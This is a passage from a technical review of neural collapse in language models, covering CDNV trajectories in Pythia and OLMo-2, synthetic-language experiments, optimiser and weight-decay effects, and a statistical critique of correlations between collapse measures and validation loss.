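Abrahao also points out that OLMo-2's minimum, at 21 billion tokens, falls within Pythia's range of 8 to 67 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMo-2 has no public checkpoint between 1 and 21 billion tokens, so the true minimum could lie anywhere in that gap or somewhat after it. The peak is also based on a single checkpoint. OLMo-2 does add a much longer run, in which the recovery partly reverses after 1.3 trillion tokens.

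### Why category-level CDNV is lowest early

In the Pythia runs, the standard CDNV between categories is lowest between steps 256 and 1,000, at 3.1 to 4.9, and ends at 4.8 to 9.0. This follows largely from the shares. If the category share is $B$, the CDNV weighted by position is

$$\frac{1-B}{2B},$$

which is 2.0 for a share of 0.20 and 7.8 for a share of 0.06. Abrahao's average over pairs of categories weights them differently, but it also rises when categories account for less of the variance.

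A model can predict much better while this ratio gets worse. Take two nouns, "dog" and "cat", and two verbs, "ran" and "sat", all equally common. The first coordinate of a context embedding is 2 before a noun and −2 before a verb. The second is $s$ before "dog" and "ran" and $-s$ before "cat" and "sat". The unembedding vectors are $(1,1)$ for "dog", $(1,-1)$ for "cat", $(-1,1)$ for "ran" and $(-1,-1)$ for "sat". The loss then splits into a part for the category and a part for the token within it:

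$$\log(1+e^{-4}) + \log(1+e^{-2s}).$$

The variance within each category is $s^2$ and the category means are 4 apart, so the CDNV between nouns and verbs is $s^2/16$. As $s$ grows from 0.5 to 4, the loss falls from 0.33 to 0.02 nats, but the CDNV rises from 0.016 to 1. The CDNV rises because the model has added a distinction within each category, while the distance between the categories has stayed the same.

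Real models plausibly learn in a similar order, first distinguishing broad kinds of words and later choosing among similar words. In the four finished models for which Abrahao split the loss, most of the remaining loss (59 to 64%) came from choosing the right token within one of ten categories.

The example does not explain why the context share rises too, because its contexts collapse completely onto their class means. The rise would fit Abrahao's view that this variance stores information about the context, but Abrahao presents the trajectories only as consistent with that view. Testing it would require changing the amount of information in the text and checking whether the trajectory changes too.

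In the TinyStories grid, by contrast, CDNV falls with more training. The two sets of measurements differ in metric and weighting, and they may also cover different stages of training. Ten passes through TinyStories total 4.7 billion tokens, which Pythia processes by about step 2,200, before its category share reaches its minimum. However, the ten-pass TinyStories models probably received at least as many weight updates as Pythia. Checkpoints from within the first pass would show whether the TinyStories models also have an early peak.

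### Synthetic languages with one label per context

Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small artificial languages in which every context has one label and the model sees each context thousands of times. Theory predicts a simplex ETF for such labels, which places all classes at equal distances, so a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

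The simplest language combines two colours with four shapes, which gives eight labels. Each of the 800 examples has three tokens: an ID number, a shade such as dark red, and a variant of a shape such as small circle. The model has to predict the label, in this case "red circle". Each ID occurs only once, so every context is unique, but the ID carries no information about the colour or shape.

The transformers had 1 to 8 layers and widths from 4 to 64, and trained for 10,000 epochs with all 800 examples in every update. At each epoch, Zhao and colleagues computed the dot product between the last-layer embeddings of every pair of examples. They then correlated this 800-by-800 matrix with two idealised ones:

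| Pair of examples | Semantic matrix | Simplex ETF matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue square | 0 | 0 |

The semantic matrix counts shared attributes, whereas the other matrix records only whether the labels are the same. Early in training, the correlation with the semantic matrix came close to 1 in some models. In the largest model, the graded pattern was clear at epoch 30 but had faded by epoch 10,000, and by then the embeddings had moved towards the simplex ETF. Larger models came closer to the semantic structure early on and to the simplex ETF later, so the early semantic structure does not result from too little capacity.

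The two correlations are harder to interpret because the idealised matrices are themselves correlated, at about 0.71 for eight equally common labels. A perfectly collapsed model would therefore have a correlation of about 0.71 with the semantic matrix, so values have to be compared with that level instead of zero.

To address this overlap, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. In an exact simplex ETF, all such pairs are equally similar, so sharing a colour makes no difference. Early in training, pairs that shared an attribute were clearly more similar than pairs that didn't, but this difference later shrank. Variation within each label also fell during training. Both results support a real change from semantic structure to label structure.

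The change is strongest in the last layer. In the colour and shape language, earlier and middle layers can keep their semantic structure after the last layer has largely lost it. Measurements taken one layer before the last, such as Abrahao's, could therefore miss part of a late collapse.

### Unequal classes and sentence structure

The other two languages are closer to natural text. One uses a fixed sentence template in which the subject and verb categories together determine the object category. There are ten categories of each, and the verb categories follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and most are rare. The dataset has 10,000 examples in 100 classes of different sizes. Because the classes are so unequal, Zhao and colleagues replaced the simplex ETF matrix with one based on SELI, the geometry for unbalanced classes discussed above.

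The semantic pattern again appeared first and weakened later, but the final embeddings still had structure that SELI does not explain. SELI is only an approximate reference because the tests of it closest to this setting used classes of only two sizes.

The third language has sentences with a branching structure, marked by brackets. The branching determines which earlier word the category of the last word depends on, so a model can't find that earlier word by counting back a fixed number of positions. In this language, with 2,000 examples and 16 labels, the semantic pattern peaked later and remained faintly visible at epoch 10,000. It was strongest in models of width 8 and 16.

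Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure is harder to learn and favours solutions with fewer dimensions. Width 8 also has too few dimensions, since a simplex ETF with 16 labels needs 15. Width 16 has enough, so a lack of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

### A bag-of-words model of the transition

To find out why semantic structure comes first, Zhao and colleagues analysed a model without attention or layers. It adds up one learned vector per input feature and rescales the sum to length 1:

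$$h_i = \frac{Hx_i}{\|Hx_i\|}.$$

$x_i$ marks the features of example $i$, and the columns of $H$ are the features' vectors. The analysis uses a simplified version in which each example has an ID, a colour and a shape, without the different shades and variants. The unembedding vectors are fixed as a simplex ETF.

Suppose there are $m$ examples per label, and let $B$ be the matrix that records which attributes each label has. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the starting values, the first gradient step moves the unscaled embeddings by approximately

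$$\alpha\eta\, W(I + m\,B^\top B)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ depends on the initial lengths. Each column of this matrix is the movement for one label, and the entries of $B^\top B$ count shared attributes. With $m = 100$, a red circle moves 201 parts towards the unembedding vector for "red circle", 100 parts towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, and 0 parts towards the rest.

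This happens because examples share features. Every red example changes the vector for "red", which also moves all the other red examples. An example's ID vector changes only in response to that example, so it starts with far less influence.

During long training, the ID vectors become important because they let the model place each example independently. Zhao and colleagues proved that the best solution is then a simplex ETF, but they assumed that training reaches it. In simulations with 40 examples and 100,000 steps, the model showed both stages, and learning the unembedding vectors as well only delayed the second stage.

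The rescaling is essential, since without it the embeddings keep their semantic structure even at the end of training. It is also realistic, because language models normalise their last layer. The ID token is less realistic, because although a long passage of text is usually unique, a language model has to compute what makes it unique from words that also occur elsewhere.

### Why the endings differ

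Abrahao takes the partial recovery in Pythia and OLMo-2 as evidence against extending the synthetic result to real language models. The results disagree less than this suggests, because the category share falls for different reasons in the synthetic setting and in real models.

In the colour and shape language, suppose that contexts have collapsed onto their labels and that the two colours are the categories. The semantic matrix and the simplex ETF then imply definite variance shares, which can be set beside those measured in Pythia:

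| | Category | Identity within category | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic geometry | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Simplex ETF | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Pythia near its peak | 15 to 21% | About 11 to 19% | 66 to 68% |
| Pythia near its minimum | About 6% | At most about 11% | More than 83% |

In the synthetic language, the variance moves from categories to individual labels, whereas in Pythia it moves to context. Pythia's token identity share seems to shrink along with its category share. The fall in the category share is therefore not the start of convergence to a simplex ETF that the later recovery interrupts.

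Differences in training conditions also make this plausible. The synthetic models trained on each example 10,000 times, always with the same label. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the Pile, and OLMo-2 trained for roughly one pass over its data. Real text also has ambiguous next tokens and a vocabulary much larger than the model's width.

A decisive experiment would train the same small language model on real text in two runs with the same number of updates. One run would use new text throughout, and the other would repeat a fixed sample until the training loss was close to its minimum. The variance shares would have to be measured on training text. If only the repeated run ended with a context share near zero, repetition would explain most of the difference. If contexts stayed spread out in both runs, even at very low training loss, the unequal token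 frequencies or the limited number of dimensions would be a more likely cause.

The synthetic languages would separate the effects of repetition and predictable labels more cleanly. Drawing new examples with new IDs at every step would remove repetition but keep the labels predictable. Making some labels random would add ambiguity. Running all four combinations would show which matters more for the final geometry.

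### Phases in the overall spread

The variance shares depend on how tokens are grouped. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), used measures that ignore the next token altogether. They took the last-layer vector at the end of each of 15,000 web text sequences and computed how much of the total variance, $p_i$, lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

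$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

which is 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions and lower if a few of them dominate.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank first falls quickly while the learning rate rises. It then grows two- to threefold, and later falls again as variance concentrates in the leading directions. Li and colleagues call these the warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. With more training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model seems to go through further rounds of expansion and compression.

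These phases could correspond to the peak, decline and recovery of the category share. The means of ten categories span at most nine dimensions, so a larger category share tends to concentrate the variance and lower the effective rank. This is still a conjecture, since Abrahao has not yet compared the two measures on the same checkpoints. Pythia-1B would be a useful test because Li and colleagues include it among the models that go through the compression phase, yet its category share does not recover. Compression therefore does not seem to require stronger categories.

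Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a linear toy model trained with cross-entropy. Common classes separate first, and the embeddings then spread out as predictions for these classes become more confident. Rare classes separate last. They mostly reuse directions that are already strong, because each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current strength.

In the toy model, the rises and falls during training occur only when class frequencies are unequal and there are fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition is missing, the embeddings only expand and then level off. Both conditions hold in language models, and both rule out an ordinary simplex ETF. The same features of the data and architecture might therefore prevent full collapse and cause the rises and falls. The toy model is too simple to establish this for transformers.

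The leading directions also matter less for performance than their variance suggests. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, no better than guessing. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. A statistic based on total variance can therefore change a lot without a comparable change in the model's abilities.

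### Weight decay and the optimiser

In the TinyStories grid, models trained with weight decay of 0.1 generally end with lower CDNV than those trained with 0.0005 and, in longer runs, better alignment. The benefit may take time to appear because weight decay acts slowly. If each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, for learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, then without gradients they halve after about $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, halving takes about 1.4 million steps with weight decay of 0.0005 and 6,900 with 0.1.

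How the optimiser applies weight decay also matters. The original Adam adds the penalty to the gradient and then rescales the sum (coupled weight decay), while AdamW, which was used for Pythia and OLMo-2, shrinks the weights separately (decoupled weight decay). Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared the two methods in image classifiers. Most of their 3,888 planned runs used one of two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 or VGG9, on one of three ten-class datasets. They also trained a larger ResNet50 on ImageNet and a small vision transformer, but no language models.

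One quantity tracked during training was the sum of the unembedding vectors. In full neural collapse this sum must be zero, because the vectors line up with the centred class means, which add up to zero. For one example with context embedding $h$, the cross-entropy gradient for class $c$ is $(p_c - 1)h$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c h$ otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the sum only through weight decay, which shrinks it exponentially.

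An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient breaks this cancellation. In a simplified case with $K$ classes, one class's weight rises by a fixed amount while the other $K-1$ each fall by the same amount. With decoupled weight decay, each coordinate of the sum settles at magnitude $(K-2)/\lambda$. With coupled weight decay, the penalty can eventually reverse the sign of the update, and the sum can return to zero if the learning rate decreases suitably. Adam and AdamW behave like smoother versions of this optimiser.

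The measured alignment between unembedding vectors and class means fits this account. The study reports a distance between the two sets, which translates into one overall cosine:

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Cosine, standard settings | Cosine, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Coupled | 0.94 | Above 0.99 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Decoupled | 0.68 | Above 0.99 |
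| Adam | Coupled | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The standard settings come from training ResNet9 on images of clothing. Gradient descent reaches nearly perfect alignment with either kind of weight decay when its other settings are well chosen, but AdamW does not.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay for neural collapse. However, AdamW, which decouples weight decay, had less variation within classes than Adam in its best run, and its class means were closer to a simplex ETF. AdamW did worse on the sum of the unembedding vectors and their alignment with the class means. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector would change both measures without changing the predictions. Subtracting the average unembedding vector before measuring alignment would show how much of the difference remains.

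Some weight decay seemed necessary in practice. Without it, networks trained by gradient descent for 2,000 epochs still had about ten times as much variation within classes as the best network trained with weight decay for 200 epochs. Momentum also did more than speed up training, since two runs with almost the same final training loss could differ clearly in their collapse statistics.

The vision transformer, the closest of these networks to a language model, gave less clear results. As weight decay increased, alignment first improved and then worsened with both Adam and AdamW, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to language models. The TinyStories grid varies the strength of weight decay but not how the optimiser applies it. Retraining a few of its models with Adam and AdamW, and centring the unembedding vectors before measuring alignment, would test whether the findings hold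 there.

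## Relation to validation loss

Most collapse statistics correlate strongly with validation loss across the TinyStories grid. Among 21 models of the same size and training length, the correlations are weaker, and one disappears. Wu and Papyan report each correlation as an $R^2$, the share of the variation in loss that a straight line fitted to the statistic accounts for. This $R^2$ is the square of the correlation coefficient $r$, so an $R^2$ of 0.81 means that $r$ is 0.9 or −0.9.

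### Correlations across the grid

The final version of the paper gives these values for 230 models:

| Property | Main statistic | $R^2$ | Other versions of the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variability | Log of the $k = 2$ CDNV | 0.92 | |
| Nearest-centre agreement | Share of validation positions | 0.89 | |
| Equinormness | Variation in log lengths | 0.86 | Average log length, 0.86 |
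| Hyperspherical uniformity | Variation in log distances | 0.84 | Average log distance, 0.82 |
| Equiangularity | Variation in interference | 0.79 | Average interference, 0.56; simplex ETF error, 0.74 |
| Uniform duality | Variation in alignment | 0.69 | Variation in dot products, 0.75 |
| Self-duality | Average alignment | 0.31 | Average dot product, 0.69; self-duality error, 0.67 |

"Variation" is the coefficient of variation. The two error measures use formulas from an earlier review of neural collapse.

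The average length of the class means has an $R^2$ of 0.86, as high as that of equinormness, although neural collapse predicts only that the lengths become equal, not that they grow. Length also affects other measures in the table. The $k = 2$ CDNV falls whenever all the embeddings get longer, so some of its $R^2$ of 0.92 may come from longer vectors instead of tighter classes. The average dot product between class means and unembedding vectors, which depends on their lengths, has an $R^2$ of 0.69, compared with only 0.31 for the average cosine, which does not depend on length.

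Two of the values changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the first preprint, Wu and Papyan gave 0.73 for hyperspherical uniformity and 0.35 for equiangularity, and called the link with equiangularity negligible. The coefficient of variation for interference also changed, from about 100–300 to about 4,000–10,000.

The new range is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages. The coefficient times the average interference should equal the standard deviation of the cosines. For the largest model, trained for ten epochs, the average is 0.000519, so even a coefficient of 4,000 would imply a standard deviation of about 2. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1. The old range would imply a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.16, which is possible. The plotted coefficient and the reported average therefore cannot both follow the printed definitions, and the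 $R^2$ of 0.79 is unreliable until someone recomputes it.

The $R^2$ of 0.79 for equiangularity does not show whether lower loss goes with more or less equal angles. Wu and Papyan describe the variation in interference as rising with width and depth, which would link lower loss to less equal angles. But the axis ranges in their plots shift lower with longer training, from about 6,000–10,000 after one epoch to 4,000–7,000 after ten, which would link lower loss to more equal angles.

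### How size and training time can produce the correlations

Larger models and models trained for longer have lower validation loss, and most of the geometric statistics also change with size and training. Loss and these statistics can therefore correlate even if neither affects the other. If loss and log CDNV both depend on a single measure of scale and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with scale. For example, two correlations of magnitude 0.98 give a product of magnitude 0.96, whose square is 0.92, the value in the table.

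Correlations that strong are plausible here because the grid covers a wide range of validation loss, from about 4 nats in the worst models to about 1 in the best. The typical probability of the actual next token therefore rises from 2% to 37%. Over this range, almost any quantity that changes steadily with width will correlate with the loss. Even the uniformity of random directions would, since it improves with width without any learning. A metric can itself produce a trend, as happened with the perfect rank correlation between variability and prediction quality that Abrahao withdrew.

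A better analysis would predict both the loss and the statistic from width, depth, number of epochs and weight decay, then correlate the residuals. Wu and Papyan do not report these partial correlations, but anyone could compute them from their published result files without training a model. The residuals would still reflect any effect of batch size that the other variables do not capture.

### Twenty-one models of one size

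The seed experiment deals with the same problem by design, because its 21 models differ only in the order of their training data. Wu and Papyan tested seven statistics:

| Property | $R^2$ | Size of $r$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-centre agreement | 0.490 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.488 | 0.70 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | 0.322 | 0.57 | 0.0063 |
| Equiangularity | 0.219 | 0.47 | 0.0317 |
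| Within-class variability | 0.192 | 0.44 | 0.0485 |
| Equinormness | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.487 |
| Uniform duality | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.978 |

The measures rank very differently here than in the grid. Variability drops from first place to fifth, and the correlation for equinormness falls from 0.86 to almost zero. This is what one would expect if model size and training time had produced much of the original correlations.

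The $p$-values come from the permutation test described earlier. If loss were unrelated to a statistic, every assignment of losses to models would be equally likely, so $p$ is the fraction of shuffles that give an $R^2$ at least as large as the observed one.

For example, if a statistic takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 across four models whose losses are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the $R^2$ is 1. Of the 24 possible orders of the losses, only this one and its reverse give an $R^2$ of 1, so $p$ is $2/24$, or 0.083. Even a perfect correlation across four models would therefore not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

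Twenty-one losses have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ possible orders, so Wu and Papyan drew 10,000 shuffles at random. The $p$-value of 0.0001 for agreement corresponds to about one shuffle in 10,000. The test does not require normally distributed data, but it can only rule out chance. It cannot show that the statistic influences the loss or exclude a third factor that affects both.

The experiment is also too small to measure the links precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the $R^2$ of agreement runs from about 0.15 to 0.76. The high $p$-value for uniform duality is similarly inconclusive, because the data are compatible with a true $R^2$ of up to 0.19.

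The grid values for uniformity and equiangularity changed between the two versions of the paper, but the seed results are the same to the last printed digit. Either the revision affected only the grid, or Wu and Papyan did not recompute the seed results with the new method. This uncertainty matters most for hyperspherical uniformity, which has one of the two strongest links in the table.

### Seven tests and a stricter threshold

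Wu and Papyan count five of the seven results as significant at $p < 0.05$. But a false positive is more likely with seven tests than with one. If none of the statistics were related to loss and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one $p$-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/7 \approx 0.0071$. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The results for agreement, hyperspherical uniformity and self-duality remain significant, but the result for within-class variability, the defining property of neural collapse, does not.

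Self-duality passes narrowly, with a $p$-value corresponding to 63 of 10,000 shuffles against a limit of 71. Another 10,000 shuffles would typically differ by about eight, so repeating the test on the same models could put self-duality over the limit. The usual formula for normally distributed data gives a $p$-value of 0.0073, which is slightly too high to pass. Holm's method is a less strict correction that also limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the third-smallest $p$-value with 0.01, and the same three results pass by a wider margin.

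Correcting for seven comparisons is debatable, because the grid analysis uses 14 versions of the statistics, including averages, coefficients of variation and error measures. If Wu and Papyan had also considered all 14 for the seed experiment, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0036, and only agreement and uniformity would remain significant.

### The reversal of the two dualities

Uniform duality has a much stronger link to loss than self-duality does across the grid, but self-duality has the stronger link among the seeds. Wu and Papyan conclude that model capacity may explain the link between uniform duality and loss, while self-duality is a fine-grained indicator of generalisation.

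The first half of this conclusion fits the evidence. The coefficient of variation for alignment and the loss both fall as width increases, so they correlate when width varies, but the correlation disappears when width is fixed.

The second half is weaker, because the $R^2$ of self-duality hardly changes, from 0.31 across the grid to 0.32 among the seeds. Self-duality therefore moves up only relative to other statistics whose links to validation loss have weakened. With 230 models, an $R^2$ of 0.31 is far beyond what chance would produce, although Wu and Papyan call the relationship across the grid negligible.

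It is also uncertain whether the correlations for the two dualities differ, even though only one is significant. A rough test that treats them as independent gives a $p$-value of about 0.06 for the difference. Both correlations come from the same 21 models, so a proper test would need the results for each model.

Uniform duality is the standard deviation of the alignments divided by their average. If the average really does track loss between seeds and this ratio doesn't, the standard deviation must also track loss, changing in about the same proportion as the average. Models with better average alignment would then also have a wider spread of alignment among tokens. This would be evidence against uniform duality as a goal for training.

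### From correlation to cause

Because some correlations persist at a fixed model size, Wu and Papyan suggest that neural collapse is "possibly a factor of generalization in its own right". The seed experiment is the best evidence for this in language models because it removes the largest confounders, but several problems remain.

The table does not give the signs of the correlations, and an $R^2$ of 0.49 could also mean that models with lower loss have less uniform class means. Wu and Papyan take the links to be in the favourable direction, which is plausible given the trends in the grid. But the results for the dualities show that patterns in the grid need not hold among models of one size, so the direction needs to be reported separately.

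The 21 losses probably differ very little. The paper does not list them, but models that differ only in the order of their training data usually perform almost equally well. If the losses had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, for example, an $r$ of 0.7 would mean that an increase of one standard deviation in agreement goes with a fall of 0.0035 nats in loss, about a thousandth of the range across the grid. A high $R^2$ therefore does not mean that collapse makes a large practical difference.

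Models trained for the same number of epochs can also differ in how much they have learned. The learning rate starts at its highest value, with no warm-up, and then falls steadily. A model that gets an unhelpful sequence of batches early on may finish slightly behind the others, with a higher loss and a less developed geometry, as if it had trained for less time. Training progress could then explain the correlations among the seeds, as it can across the grid.

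Agreement has an additional problem because it is computed from the same validation positions and token scores as the loss. The model and the nearest-centre rule agree whenever both choose the actual next token, so a model that predicts the next token correctly at more positions will tend to have both higher agreement and lower loss. The other six statistics do not have this overlap because they come from the training text and the weights.

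Validation loss is also an imperfect measure of generalisation, which strictly means the gap between performance on training data and on new data. After a single epoch, a model has seen each story only once, so its training and validation losses should be close. Differences in validation loss between the seeds then mostly reflect how well the models learned the text overall. Comparing each statistic with the gap would be a more direct test, and the models trained for ten epochs would suit it better because they have had more opportunity to memorise.

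Finally, the experiment covers only one small, briefly trained architecture, and different statistics could be linked to validation loss in a twelve-layer model or after ten epochs. Repeating the experiment at two or three other points in the grid would show whether the same three links recur.

### Training collapse and test collapse in image models

Researchers had debated the link between collapse and generalisation in image classifiers before anyone measured collapse in language models. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran argued that much of the confusion came from not distinguishing collapse on training data from collapse on test data.

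"Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning" defines two versions of collapse for test data. In strong test collapse, the network maps each new example to the point for its most probable class. The paper considers this unrealistic because the definition applies to training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse only requires the network to map each new example to one of the class points, even if it is the wrong one.

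Hui and colleagues trained common image networks on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In most cases, the within-class variance of the training images became very small relative to the variance between classes. For the test images, this ratio stayed clearly above zero in every case. They concluded that neural collapse is mainly a result of optimisation and that its connection to generalisation is unclear.

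Training collapse and test collapse can move in opposite directions. When researchers increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, variance fell on the test images and rose on the training images, while test performance improved. They stopped each run at the same very low training loss, and they expected the training variance to reach zero for every dataset size if training continued forever. The opposite trends therefore apply to training of finite length.

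In another experiment, Hui and colleagues tested whether collapsed embeddings are useful for a new task. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, saved copies during training, and then fine-tuned each copy to recognise eight individual classes. Copies with more collapse on the training data were less accurate on the new task. The same happened when a network learned to separate odd from even digits and then had to recognise all ten.

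In the extreme case, if all odd digits share one embedding and all even digits share another, a classifier that uses only these embeddings can predict only one digit for each group. With ten equally common digits, it is right at most 20% of the time. Nobody has run the corresponding test on the TinyStories models.

Hui and colleagues also pointed out that a network can perform well without collapsing on its training set. A network trained for less than one epoch does not fit that set closely enough to collapse, yet it can perform as well as one trained to zero error. This argument applies to large language models, which often train for about one epoch.

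Their warning about test variance is also relevant to the seed experiment. They noted that any model with lower test error should be expected to have lower test variance, because widely scattered embeddings would lead to noisy decisions. The correlation between the two is therefore little evidence that one causes the other. After a single epoch, a language model should behave almost the same on training and validation text, so Wu and Papyan's variability statistic is close to a measure of test variance. By the same reasoning, it should correlate modestly with validation loss. But lower loss does not always come with lower variability in language models, since Pythia's validation loss keeps improving while its category-level CDNV gets worse.

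### Experiments that change collapse directly

Changing the amount of collapse and measuring performance is a stronger test than correlation. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They added a term to the training objective that kept the CDNV high in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Training and validation accuracy were about the same as without the term. They report that networks trained to collapse generalised equally well.

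Han and colleagues compared collapse with flatness, which describes how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly. Their version, relative flatness, also accounts for the size of the weights, so rescaling parts of the network does not affect it. Networks pushed away from flat solutions took much longer to generalise. They also proved that collapse leads to relative flatness under standard assumptions. In their account, generalisation depends on flatness, and collapse often accompanies good generalisation because it is one of several ways to reach a flat solution.

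Part of the evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, holding out half of the examples. The CDNV began to fall during memorisation, before the network generalised, while relative flatness improved sharply only around the time generalisation began. The timing alone does not rule out a causal role for collapse, since a cause can come before its effect, so the experiments that changed collapse directly are better evidence.

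These results weaken the general claim that collapse is necessary, but they do not settle the question for language models. Han and colleagues changed within-class variability, which has one of the weaker links to loss in the seed experiment, and did not separately change uniformity or alignment. They also measured accuracy, whereas Wu and Papyan measured cross-entropy loss, which can change even when the top prediction stays the same. In their experiments on pretrained language models, Han and colleagues changed flatness instead of collapse and used SST-5, a task that sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment.

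Some related work uses collapse as a training target for language models. Wu and Papyan mention that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with their hyperspherical uniformity objective. The tasks had only two classes, so they avoided the crowding and ambiguity of next-token prediction. A literature search found no experiment that pushes a causal language model towards or away from collapse during pretraining and then measures validation loss, so evidence on whether collapse itself affects the loss is missing.

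Such an experiment would be feasible with the architecture from the seed experiment, which took Wu and Papyan at most eight hours per epoch on one graphics processor. One epoch each for twenty seeds with a penalty on the CDNV, twenty with a reward for it and twenty with neither would take at most 480 hours. The penalty should use the standard CDNV, which does not depend on scale. A fourth group could receive the same penalty with the token labels shuffled, to check whether any change in loss comes from collapse or from the extra term in the objective. Separate runs that target uniformity and alignment would test the properties most strongly linked to validation loss across seeds.
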